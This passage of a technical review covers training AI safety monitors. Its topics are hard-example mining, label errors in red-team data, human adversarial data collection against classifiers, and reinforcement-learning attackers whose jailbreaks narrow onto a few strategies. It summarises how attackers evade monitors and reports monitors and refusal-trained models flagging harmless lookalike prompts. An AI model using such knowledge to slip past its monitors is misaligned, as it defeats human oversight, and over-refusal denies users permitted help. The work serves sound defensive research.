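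Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues later proved in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* that one version of mining gives exactly the same result as training on the whole pool. Their algorithm trains a classifier on a small working set and drops the examples that the classifier gets right by more than a fixed margin. It then adds examples from the pool that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and repeats. The proof is for support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier whose loss is exactly zero on any example it gets right by more than the margin. Once the working set includes every hard example in the pool, the examples outside it have zero loss and can't change the result. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the proof doesn't cover monitors that use it. Even where the proof holds, mining only saves computation, and the final classifier is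 no better prepared for attacks missing from the pool than one trained on the whole pool.

For neural networks, Shrivastava and colleagues moved the selection into each training step. Their program computes the loss on about 4,000 regions from two images and updates the network on 128 of those with the highest loss. On a standard test, this raised mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects without false detections, from 67.2 to 69.9. Updating on 2,048 regions, including easy ones, gave 68.7. Mining increased the time for each training step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds.

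Overlapping regions tend to have high losses together, so the program keeps only the region with the highest loss from any group that overlaps heavily. Without a similar step, a monitor's mined attacks could come largely from one family. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector MTK on Llama-3 missed nearly all SAA attacks but caught most attacks from the other eleven families. In a pool with 100 attacks from each family, SAA would make up 8 percent of the attacks but about 30 percent of those MTK missed. A developer could limit this by capping the number of mined attacks from each family.

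### Hard negatives and hard positives

A positive is an example of what a classifier is meant to detect, which for a safety monitor is a harmful text. A hard negative is a harmless text that looks harmful, such as a security engineer's question about a known software flaw. An attack that the monitor misses is a hard positive. Object detection researchers mostly used mining to find hard negatives, because images contain so much background, while red-teaming mostly produces hard positives.

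Training on missed attacks raises the monitor's scores for those attacks and for texts that resemble them, including harmless ones, so false alarms tend to rise, as they did with Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5. Training on hard negatives has the opposite effect, lowering the scores of harmless lookalikes along with those of some real attacks. When the training set has both, the monitor has to learn to distinguish attacks from harmless lookalikes by something other than appearance.

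Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured these effects on two models trained to refuse. They gave each model 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, sampled 64 responses to each prompt, and had three classifiers vote on whether each response was harmful. They defined a prompt's hardness as the share of its responses voted harmful. They dropped the prompts that never produced a harmful response, about half of the total, and the handful that always did, because those had no safe response to train on.

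They then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of the remaining prompts and another on a random half. Two more copies also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table gives results in percent for the larger model, Llama-3-8B.

| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
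| No extra training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half plus lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half plus lookalikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

After training on jailbreaks alone, the model refused most prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data reversed more than half of the increase in these refusals, but the share of jailbreaks that succeeded rose by three to five percentage points. With lookalikes included, training on the hardest half stopped more jailbreaks than training on the random half, but the model also refused many more harmless lookalikes. The smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same tradeoff. After training on the hardest half, 3.4 percent of jailbreaks succeeded and the model refused 66.2 percent of lookalikes, compared with 6.8 and 52.4 percent for the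 random half.

It's therefore unclear whether the hardest prompts made the models better at recognizing harm or only more inclined to refuse. Repeating the experiment on a monitor could settle this, because the operator could compare the two training sets at the same false-positive rate. "Hardest" is also relative, since a prompt had to work only about 9 percent of the time to be in the larger model's hardest half. On jailbreaks from another collection, WildGuardMix, the larger model's gains nearly vanished. The jailbreaks' success rate was 3.2 percent before training, 2.9 percent after training on the hardest half plus lookalikes, and 4.4 percent after training on the random half plus lookalikes.

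Developers can also generate hard negatives. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a moderation model that checks an image against a question about a type of harmful content. A language model pairs images with near-miss questions from a related category, so a violent image might come with a question about hate. A second model filters these pairs before training, presumably because some of the images do contain the related harm.

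### Examples that are too hard

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, found that the hardest negatives could ruin training altogether. FaceNet is a Google network that turns a picture of a face into a list of 128 numbers, so that pictures of the same person end up close together. It trains on three pictures at a time: an anchor, a positive that shows the same person, and a negative that shows someone else. If d₊ is the squared distance from the anchor to the positive and d₋ is the squared distance to the negative, then

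loss = max(0, d₊ − d₋ + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least 0.2.

Choosing the hardest negatives early in training could make the network collapse, so that it gave every face the same numbers. These negatives are closer to the anchor than the positive is (d₋ < d₊), so the loss is above 0.2. If every face has the same numbers, both distances are zero and the loss is exactly 0.2. A network that stops telling faces apart therefore has a lower loss than one that keeps confusing them, which may explain the collapse.

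Schroff and colleagues used "semi-hard" negatives instead, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than 0.2. If d₊ is 0.5, these are the negatives with d₋ between 0.5 and 0.7. Their loss is below 0.2, so a collapse would raise it. They searched for negatives within batches of about 1,800 pictures because searching the whole collection would have been impractical and would have returned mostly mislabelled or poor-quality pictures.

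Monitors usually train on a different loss, but they could also collapse, as Mądry and colleagues' small digit classifiers did when trained against PGD. A common remedy is to train on moderately hard examples, and friendly adversarial training does much the same with image attacks that only just succeed. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) also settled on semi-hard negatives, after finding that models trained only on hard negatives did no better than models trained on random ones.

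*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. After ordinary training on about 127,000 examples, the model judged each example several times. An example counted as hard if some verdicts were right and others wrong, which excluded examples the model always got wrong. The model then learned to prefer a right answer to a wrong one on each hard example, with more weight on examples it got wrong more often.

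This stage raised the average F1 score across three detection tasks by 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the model's size. Some of the gain may come from variety. The largest model went from 83.34 to 83.59 when it trained on hard examples it had found itself, and to 84.04 when it also trained on hard examples found by three other models, each trained on a different part of the data. But those additions also made the training set larger. The results also don't separate the effect of choosing hard examples from the effect of extra training. The smallest model got worse at detecting harmful prompts, falling from 78.57 to 77.18.

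### Wrong labels among the hardest examples

A high loss means that the monitor's score and the label disagree, and sometimes the label is wrong. An experiment by Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, helps to separate this problem from hardness itself. Their image networks learn without labels, by pulling two altered versions of the same picture together and pushing other pictures away. A number β, the concentration parameter, controls which other pictures x⁻ the training uses as negatives for a picture x:

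probability of choosing x⁻ ∝ p(x⁻) · exp(β · similarity of x and x⁻)

Here p(x⁻) is how often the picture comes up in random sampling. With β = 0, the choice is random. With β = 1, a picture whose similarity to x is 2 units higher is about 7 times as likely to be chosen, and with β = 2 it is about 55 times as likely. If every negative really is different from x, training approaches a min-max problem like the one in adversarial training as β grows without limit.

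Moderate hardness helped on most image collections. On STL10, a set of photographs, accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with a standard method that uses random negatives, and the network needed only 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy the standard method reached in 400. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 3 points. Results on text were mixed. In one sentence-classification task, accuracy fell from 89.8 percent with random negatives to 89.2 percent with β = 1 and 88.7 percent with β = 2.

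Raising β too far lowered accuracy on images as well. Robinson and colleagues suspected that many of the hardest "negatives" showed the same kind of object as x. Without labels, the method could only partly correct for such errors. When they used labels to supply true matching pairs, the correction improved, and accuracy rose steadily with β before levelling off. In this experiment, at least, most of the harm seems to have come from mislabelled negatives rather than from hardness.

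Training data for search engines shows how common these errors can be. A retrieval model trains on questions, each paired with a passage that answers it and several that supposedly don't. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, annotators marked an average of only 1.1 passages per question as relevant. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70 percent were relevant. Retrieval researchers call these mislabeled passages false negatives, a term that in work on monitors usually refers to attacks the monitor missed.

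Qu and colleagues scored each model by how high it ranked the first relevant passage, with 100 meaning it always came first. A model trained on random negatives scored 33.32. Using unfiltered hard negatives from the top of the ranking lowered the score to 26.03. The team then had a slower, more accurate model read each question and passage together, and kept as negatives only the passages it scored below 0.1 for relevance. Training on these filtered hard negatives raised the score to 36.38.

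The quality of the search matters too. *Condenser* (2021) reports that unfiltered hard negatives improved a retrieval model when a better model had found them, which conflicts with the result from Qu and colleagues. In *NV-Retriever*, Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024) compared several models as searchers. The two largest, with over 7 billion parameters each, found the most useful hard negatives, while a simple word-matching method found ones worse than random. This favours capable searchers, and by analogy capable attackers, but the comparison used a filter throughout, which discarded any passage that scored at least 95 percent as high as the known relevant one.

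Developers still use these filters. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) applies the same 95 percent limit, and *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) rescores the top 200 candidates for each question so that users can remove likely errors. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which picks negatives that rank close to the relevant passage. These moderately hard negatives are more informative than easy ones and less likely to be mislabeled than the hardest ones.

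### How mining concentrates label errors

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 examples in a pool, or 2 percent, are mislabeled. A fairly good monitor scores most of these correctly, so the scores don't match the labels and the loss is high. If a harmless text is labeled harmful and scores 0.01, the slope has magnitude 0.99, close to the maximum. If the 500 examples with the highest loss include 180 of the 200 mislabeled ones, 36 percent of the mined set is mislabeled, compared with about 2 percent of a random sample. As the monitor improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so label errors can take up even more of the mined set.

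The table compares three remedies, using invented but plausible figures. Filtering drops the 200 examples with the highest loss, of which 150 are mislabelled. In relabelling, a second reviewer checks all 500 examples, corrects 90 percent of the wrong labels and mistakenly changes 2 percent of the correct ones. Mixing adds 1,500 random examples from the rest of the pool.

| Training set | Examples | Wrong labels | Percent wrong |
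| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 500 | 10 | 2 |
| Hardest examples | 500 | 180 | 36 |
| Hardest, after filtering | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Hardest, after relabelling | 500 | about 24 | 5 |
| Hardest, mixed with easier data | 2,000 | about 183 | 9 |

Filtering also throws away 50 correctly labelled examples, which are the monitor's worst real mistakes. Relabelling keeps these examples but takes the most work. Mixing leaves in all 180 labelling errors, which influence training more than their 9 percent share suggests because their gradients are so large.

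### Attacks that are hard to label

Attacks from very capable attackers probably have more label errors, because a disguise that fools the monitor may also fool the person or model that labels the data. If the labeller marks such an attack as harmless and the monitor correctly gives it a high score, mining will select it as a hard negative. Training on it then lowers the score and makes the monitor worse at catching that kind of attack than if the example had been left out.

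Labellers can also mark harmless requests as harmful. A red team may disguise a request so heavily that it no longer asks for anything harmful, but a developer who labels everything from the red team as harmful will train the monitor to flag it. Errors caused by one attacker's favourite disguise would tend to push the monitor in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

Label errors seem to be common in safety data generally. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a substantial share of a safety classifier's apparent mistakes, when checked by hand, came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Liu and colleagues had three annotators relabel examples that GuardReasoner had got wrong. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 score on harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92. The gain probably overstates the number of label errors, because the annotators saw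 the model's verdicts and explanations and rechecked only its apparent mistakes. Another monitor, LLaMA Guard 3, gained less than a point from the corrected labels.

Relabelling is especially promising for red-team data because reviewers can have information that the monitor lacks. They can see the attacker's goal, read the whole conversation and check whether the model's answer would have helped achieve that goal.

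Filtering is riskier because it can remove the strongest attacks along with the errors. Liu et al. and Gupta et al. both dropped the examples on which the model always failed. Gupta et al. lost only 5 of 5,000 prompts this way on the larger model, but a more capable attacker would produce more prompts that always work, so a developer who pays for the strongest attacks could then filter out many of them.

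Developers can add easier data gradually. Robinson and colleagues tried lowering β to 0 during training, so that negatives were selected for hardness at first and at random by the end. This made the results less sensitive to the starting value of β and had little effect on the best accuracy. A monitor's developer could similarly start with mined attacks and finish with a random sample of the whole pool.

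## Human-written attacks collected against weaker and stronger models

Mining can only select existing attacks. To get new ones, a developer can pay people to write attacks and test each attempt on a live model. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried this on models that answer questions about a text, judge whether one statement follows from another, or flag offensive or violent writing. Those models were far smaller than today's chatbots, but some of the experiments varied how strong a model people had to fool, and several compared the examples that fooled it with an equal number of ordinary ones.

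### Collection with a model in the loop

Most of this research follows a procedure like the one that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adversarial NLI*:

1. A writer gets a passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and writes a statement that fits the label.
2. The model predicts the label. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to a limit.
3. If the model is wrong, other people check the writer's label, and the team discards the example if they disagree with it.
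4. The team retrains the model on the new examples and starts another round.

For a safety monitor, the writer would look for a harmful message that scores below the threshold, and the checkers would confirm that it is harmful.

The model that writers are trying to fool determines how hard their examples have to be. An easy example is enough to fool a weak model, but a strong model gets it right, so the writer has to find a harder one. Strong attacks here are those that fooled a strong model, even if their writers were no more skilled than others.

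### Questions that fooled three models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions written to beat three models. Each model answers a question about a passage by picking out a few words from it. BiDAF is the oldest and weakest, BERT is much better, and RoBERTa is better still. All three had trained on SQuAD, a large collection of questions that people wrote with no model involved. Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, beat BiDAF 59.4 percent of the time, BERT 47.1 percent and RoBERTa 44.0 percent.

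The team collected 12,000 questions against each model and used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained new copies of all three models on each training set, and on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, averaged over ten runs. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer. Natural Questions is another set of questions collected with no model in the loop.

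| Training questions | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

On questions that had fooled RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 39.9 after training on the BiDAF set and 41.0 after training on the RoBERTa set, a difference smaller than the normal variation between runs. Both scores are far above the 22.1 it reached after training on ordinary questions. BERT did slightly better on the same test after training on the BiDAF set (42.5) than on the RoBERTa set (41.2). So attacks on a much weaker model were about as useful for training as attacks on the strong one, even when the test used attacks on the strong one. Serrano and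 colleagues' later results with deepfake detectors support the same conclusion.

RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions after training on questions collected with a stronger model in the loop. Its SQuAD score fell from 82.8 to 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1, and its Natural Questions score also fell. A monitor trained only on attacks that fooled a strong monitor could similarly get worse at catching plain harmful requests.

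Part of the explanation may be that the questions changed. Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each set. For 57 percent of the SQuAD questions, the answer appeared almost word for word in the passage, compared with 8 percent of those that fooled BiDAF. Questions that fooled the stronger models tended to need more outside knowledge and more reasoning steps. But questions requiring a comparison were more common in the BiDAF set, at 11 percent, than in the BERT set (1 percent) or the RoBERTa set (3 percent). The stronger models had probably learned to answer such questions, so writers could no longer use them to fool the models.

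Label noise may also have contributed. Other people could answer 88 percent of the questions that fooled BiDAF but only 83 percent of those that fooled RoBERTa. The team removed unanswerable questions from the test sets but did not check every training question.

Some questions were hard only for the copy of the model that people had attacked. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same data with a different random starting point, it scored 26.7 on questions where the original had scored 5.9. They suggested collecting questions against several copies at once to avoid this. Monitors also change with each retraining, so some attacks will stop working even if the new training data is unrelated to them.

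The ranking changed when the team trained on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions together with one of the three adversarial sets. RoBERTa's SQuAD score was between 86.5 and 86.7 whichever set they added. On questions that had fooled RoBERTa, it scored 45.9 with the RoBERTa set added and 42.4 with the BiDAF set, and adding the RoBERTa set also gave the best scores on the other two adversarial tests. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the hardest questions overfits to them, and that ordinary data corrects this. Adding all three sets raised the score on questions that had fooled RoBERTa to 52.7, but also tripled the number of adversarial questions.

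BiDAF itself scored lower after training on questions it had answered incorrectly than after training on ordinary ones. On new questions of the same kind, it scored 11.6 rather than 15.7. Its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9. A very small monitor might have the same problem.

### A randomized comparison with ordinary questions

Different people wrote the questions for *Beat the AI* and SQuAD, at different times. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that difference by randomly assigning crowd workers to groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model. Everyone got the same base pay, and workers in the first two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The study had 984 participants, and each group wrote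 about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages.

The team then built equal-sized training sets of about 11,300 questions. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, for example, one set got those two. A second set got two random questions on that passage from the group trying to fool BERT, whether or not they had fooled it, and a third got two from the group with no model. The table gives average F1 scores for RoBERTa on the three adversarial test collections from *Beat the AI* and on twelve other collections.

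| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Twelve other collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fooled BERT | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Random, from workers trying to fool BERT | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Random, from workers with no model | 36.8 | 57.5 |

Training on adversarial questions raised scores on adversarial tests but lowered them on most others. DROP, one of the twelve collections, was an exception: models trained on questions that fooled BERT scored 46.8 on it, and models trained on ordinary questions scored 38.9. DROP was also collected with a model in the loop.

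The second row of the table matters most for a developer deciding which red-team attempts to keep. Training on a random sample of the questions people wrote to fool the model worked as well on the adversarial tests as training on only the questions that succeeded, and nearly five points better on the other collections. Keeping only the successful attacks therefore threw away useful data, and hard-example mining carries the same risk.

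Kaushik and colleagues also tried adding each set to 23,100 ordinary questions from an earlier dataset. Training on those ordinary questions alone gave an average score of 59.1 on the twelve collections. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered the average to 55.8. Adding random questions from the same workers raised it to 60.3, and adding new ordinary questions raised it to 61.4. Bartolo and colleagues had found that mixing in ordinary data removed the harm, but they measured this on SQuAD, which the ordinary data also came from.

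The workers' incentives probably explain some of the harm. In a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 asked when something happened, compared with only 50 in a sample of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. Trying to beat one model made the questions less varied, at least in this respect.

### More rounds of collection

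Kaushik and colleagues never updated the models that people were trying to fool. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits would appear only after many rounds of writing and retraining. They used natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage, and limited the study to ten passages to make 20 rounds feasible. One group of workers wrote statements with no model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, and about 7,000 of them passed a check by other workers.

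The test set was about 1,000 statements that researchers had written about the same ten passages without trying to fool a model. Over the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the highest accuracy. By round 20, training on statements written against the updated model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4 percent, with 26 percent fewer errors than training on ordinary statements. Training on statements written against the unchanged model gave an accuracy between those two. People scored 93.2 percent. ALBERT, a newer model that nobody had tried to fool, reached 83.1 percent when trained on the ordinary statements, 84.6 percent on those written against the unchanged model and 85.8 percent on those written against the updated one.

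Updating the model seems to have made the attacks more varied as well as stronger. Once the model learned to resist a trick, workers had to find another. Statements written against the updated model used more distinct word pairs than ordinary statements (25,600 versus 23,300) and were less similar to each other. Statements written against the unchanged model were slightly more similar to each other than ordinary statements were, as expected if workers kept reusing tricks that still worked.

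This result only partly answers Kaushik and colleagues. It shows that adversarial data can improve performance on statements that nobody wrote to fool a model, but those statements were about passages the model had trained on. On two other inference tests, models trained on any of the three sets did about as well as the team's starting model. Gupta and colleagues found a similar limit in 2026 with models trained to refuse jailbreaks.

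Nie and colleagues had earlier run three much larger rounds of natural language inference, on thousands of passages. Workers wrote against BERT in the first round and against groups of increasingly well-trained RoBERTa models in the other two, with a model picked at random from the group each time. Together the rounds produced about 163,000 training examples, including many that the model got right. Workers fooled the model, and other people confirmed the label, in 18.3 percent of examples in the first round, 8.1 percent in the second and 8.6 percent in the third, which used passages from a wider range of sources. The checkers confirmed about 62 percent of the model's apparent failures in the first round but only about half in the later ones, so unchecked data would have had more label errors as the models improved.

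Nie and colleagues replaced some of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with adversarial examples, keeping the total the same. Its accuracy rose from 48.0 to 73.3 percent on examples from the first round and from 31.1 to 40.5 percent on those from the third, and barely changed on two ordinary benchmarks. This is a better result for adversarial data than Kaushik and colleagues found, but the two benchmarks came from the same collections as the ordinary training data.

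In this case, training on attacks against the weaker model did little to prepare a model for attacks on stronger ones. After BERT trained on ordinary data and first-round examples, it scored 32.6 percent on second-round examples and 29.3 percent on third-round ones, no better than guessing among three labels. This does not necessarily contradict *Beat the AI*, because the two tests differ. The RoBERTa models in the later rounds had already trained on first-round examples, so writers had to find failures that those examples had not fixed. The three models in *Beat the AI* had all trained on the same ordinary questions, so their weaknesses were more likely to overlap. Training on old attacks may therefore help less against attackers who have already adjusted to a monitor trained on those attacks.

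### Offensive language and hate speech

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used the same approach on a classifier for offensive messages, a kind of safety monitor. They started with a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. In each of three rounds, crowd workers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that got past both the original classifier and the latest version. Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to get past a classifier. The team added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one. The table gives F1 scores for detecting offensive text, which combine the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flags that are correct.

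| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.4 | 68.1 | 0 |
| With 3,000 ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| With 3,000 adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial messages by design, because every one of them had to get past it. These messages contained less profanity than ordinary messages and relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. After training on them, the classifier caught 65 percent of adversarial messages, compared with 29 percent after training on ordinary messages.

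Some of this gain came from flagging more comments of every kind, inoffensive ones included. On Wikipedia comments, the share of flags that were correct fell from 85.3 percent for the original classifier to 71.4 percent after three adversarial rounds. Combined with the share of offensive comments caught, this drop implies that the false-positive rate rose from about 1.5 to 3.8 percent. Dinan and colleagues did not compare the classifiers at equal false-positive rates, so their results overstate the advantage of adversarial data.

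Over the three rounds, workers' average score for beating the classifier fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then 1.6 out of 5. The team then had them write replies within a conversation, where a message can be harmless by itself but offensive as an answer to the one before. Against the hardened classifier, the average score rose to 2.89. Training on three rounds of single messages had given limited protection against attacks that used context. In 2026, McFadden and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which hardened malware detectors failed against modifications left out of their training.

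In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used 20 trained annotators instead of a large crowd to improve a hate-speech classifier. Over four rounds the annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54 percent of them hateful. They could try to get hateful text past the classifier or to make it flag harmless text, so the data also included hard negatives. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits of other entries that changed the correct label, such as turning an attack on a group into a defence of it. The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7 percent in the first round to 34.3, 27.8 and 27.7 percent in the next three.

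Vidgen and colleagues also trained classifiers on each round alone. The rounds were similar in size, so this gives a rough comparison of attacks on weaker and stronger classifiers. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
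| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

Training on round 2 gave a better score on the round 4 test than training on round 4. As in *Beat the AI*, attacks on a weaker model were at least as useful as attacks on a stronger one. But round 1 data was nearly useless on later tests. The biggest change in round 2 was that annotators began working from a list of 22 known ways to confuse a hate-speech classifier and making the small edits. The wider range of strategies and the paired examples may have mattered more than the strength of the classifier, but these changes came together, so we can't separate their effects.

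The team had to work to keep the data varied. Some annotators reused one sentence and changed only the name of the group, which let them cover many groups and exploit the same weakness repeatedly. The classifier learned these templates easily, and the team banned them after round 2. The classifier also did much worse on text from annotators whose work it had not seen in training. From then on, about half of each test set came from such annotators.

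On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, accuracy rose from 60 percent for the first classifier to 95 percent for the fourth. After the second stage of training, the classifier got 91 percent of hateful cases right but only 67 percent of harmless ones. The fourth classifier got 95 percent of hateful cases and 93 percent of harmless ones right, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything. But HateCheck is not a clean test of held-out attacks, because the list of tricks from round 2 targeted weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests, and 21 entries on the list matched HateCheck cases almost exactly.

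### An injury classifier and better tools

By 2022, researchers were also trying to make the attackers stronger. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a classifier to stop a story-writing model from adding injuries to its stories. They treated any injury that got through as a catastrophic failure.

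The researchers collected three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, and the language model GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases of successful attacks. Contractors then wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. People labelled every example afterwards and found that not all of them described real injuries. The researchers trained four classifiers, adding one kind of attack at a time and removing an equal number of ordinary examples to keep each training set at 166,210 examples.

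Against the classifier with no adversarial training, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Against the classifier trained on all three kinds of attack, they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The time needed with the tool rose as each kind of attack was added to the training data, even before that data included attacks made with the tool. Training on simpler attacks therefore gave some protection against a stronger method, though the number of training attacks grew along with their variety.

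This comparison is fairer than Dinan and colleagues' because the classifiers ran at similar false-positive rates, between 24.5 and 27.8 percent. On ordinary text, each missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries, so adversarial training made no measurable difference. But a false-positive rate of about 25 percent is practical only because a story-writing model can write another sentence when one is rejected. Most of the chatbot monitors that Cunningham and colleagues compared had a far stricter limit on false positives, and these results don't show whether the gains would hold at that limit.

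The remaining failures also seemed less serious. A researcher rated ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and those that fooled the more heavily trained classifiers tended to describe milder or less direct injuries. But when members of the research team used the tool themselves, they found worse failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. The contractors' slower progress had therefore made the classifier seem more robust to other people than it was. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the work needed "a more diverse pool of stronger adversarial attacks".

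## Why strong automated attackers tend to repeat themselves

Language models can write attacks much faster than contractors, so they are an obvious source of the stronger and more varied attacks that Ziegler and colleagues asked for. But training a model to succeed more often tends to make its attacks more alike. The training objective explains much of this similarity, and since 2024 researchers have tried several ways to reduce it. They tested their attacks on language models rather than safety monitors, and mostly relied on automated judges to decide which attacks worked.

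### How an attacker learns

Most trained attackers learn by reinforcement learning. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a typical setup, with a 14-billion-parameter open model as the attacker and a smaller model as the defender. Each update works like this:

1. The attacker gets a harmful request and writes 16 attacks, each meant to make the defender comply with it.
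2. The defender answers all 16.
3. A judge, in this case a classifier for harmful answers, gives each attack a reward r of 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't.
4. The program makes attacks with above-average rewards more likely and attacks with below-average rewards less likely.

The size of the change depends on (r − average) / standard deviation, where the average and standard deviation are calculated over the group of 16. If 4 attacks succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for about 1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the group has no effect. The calculation doesn't reward variety, so four copies of one successful attack count for as much as four different successful attacks.

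### How the objective narrows the attacks

An attacker trained on reward alone can drift into gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π(a) be the attacker's probability of using strategy a, π₀(a) the starting model's probability, and r(a) the strategy's success rate. Training then tries to maximize

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The first sum is the average success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker has moved from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each π(a) has to equal the same constant λ at the maximum:

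r(a) − β log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − β = λ

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a) / β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior, π₀, using the rewards as evidence. If strategies a and b start out equally likely, a ends up exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β) times as likely as b. When β is small, a strategy that is slightly more successful is therefore used much more often.

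Suppose an attacker has three equally likely strategies that work 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of attacks that use each strategy after training.

| β | Best strategy | Second | Third | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 99.3 | 0.7 | less than 0.01 | 89.9 |
| 0.5 | 40.2 | 32.9 | 26.9 | 81.3 |

With β = 0.02, a developer who collected 1,000 attacks would get about 993 that use the best strategy, 7 that use the second and probably none that use the third, although the third works most of the time. With β = 0.5, all three are well represented, but average success is about nine points lower.

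A large β also keeps the attacker close to the starting model, so if most of the starting model's strategies fail, the attacker will keep using them. Starting probabilities matter at any β, because if two strategies work equally well but one starts out 100 times as likely, it stays 100 times as likely after training.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this penalty leaves some probability on every option the starting model might choose, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But that probability can be tiny. In the example, the third strategy accounts for about 1 attack in 22,000 when β = 0.02.

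*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. In the example, the shares would be 37.5, 33.3 and 29.2 percent.

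Real attackers won't match these figures exactly, because practical algorithms only approximate the objective (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026). Attackers also learn from a limited number of attempts, so they can settle on whichever strategy works first.

### Narrowing during training

Tava followed three training runs to see when the narrowing happened. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests kept out of training. A separate model converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. Tava then averaged the distances between the embeddings of attacks on the same request.

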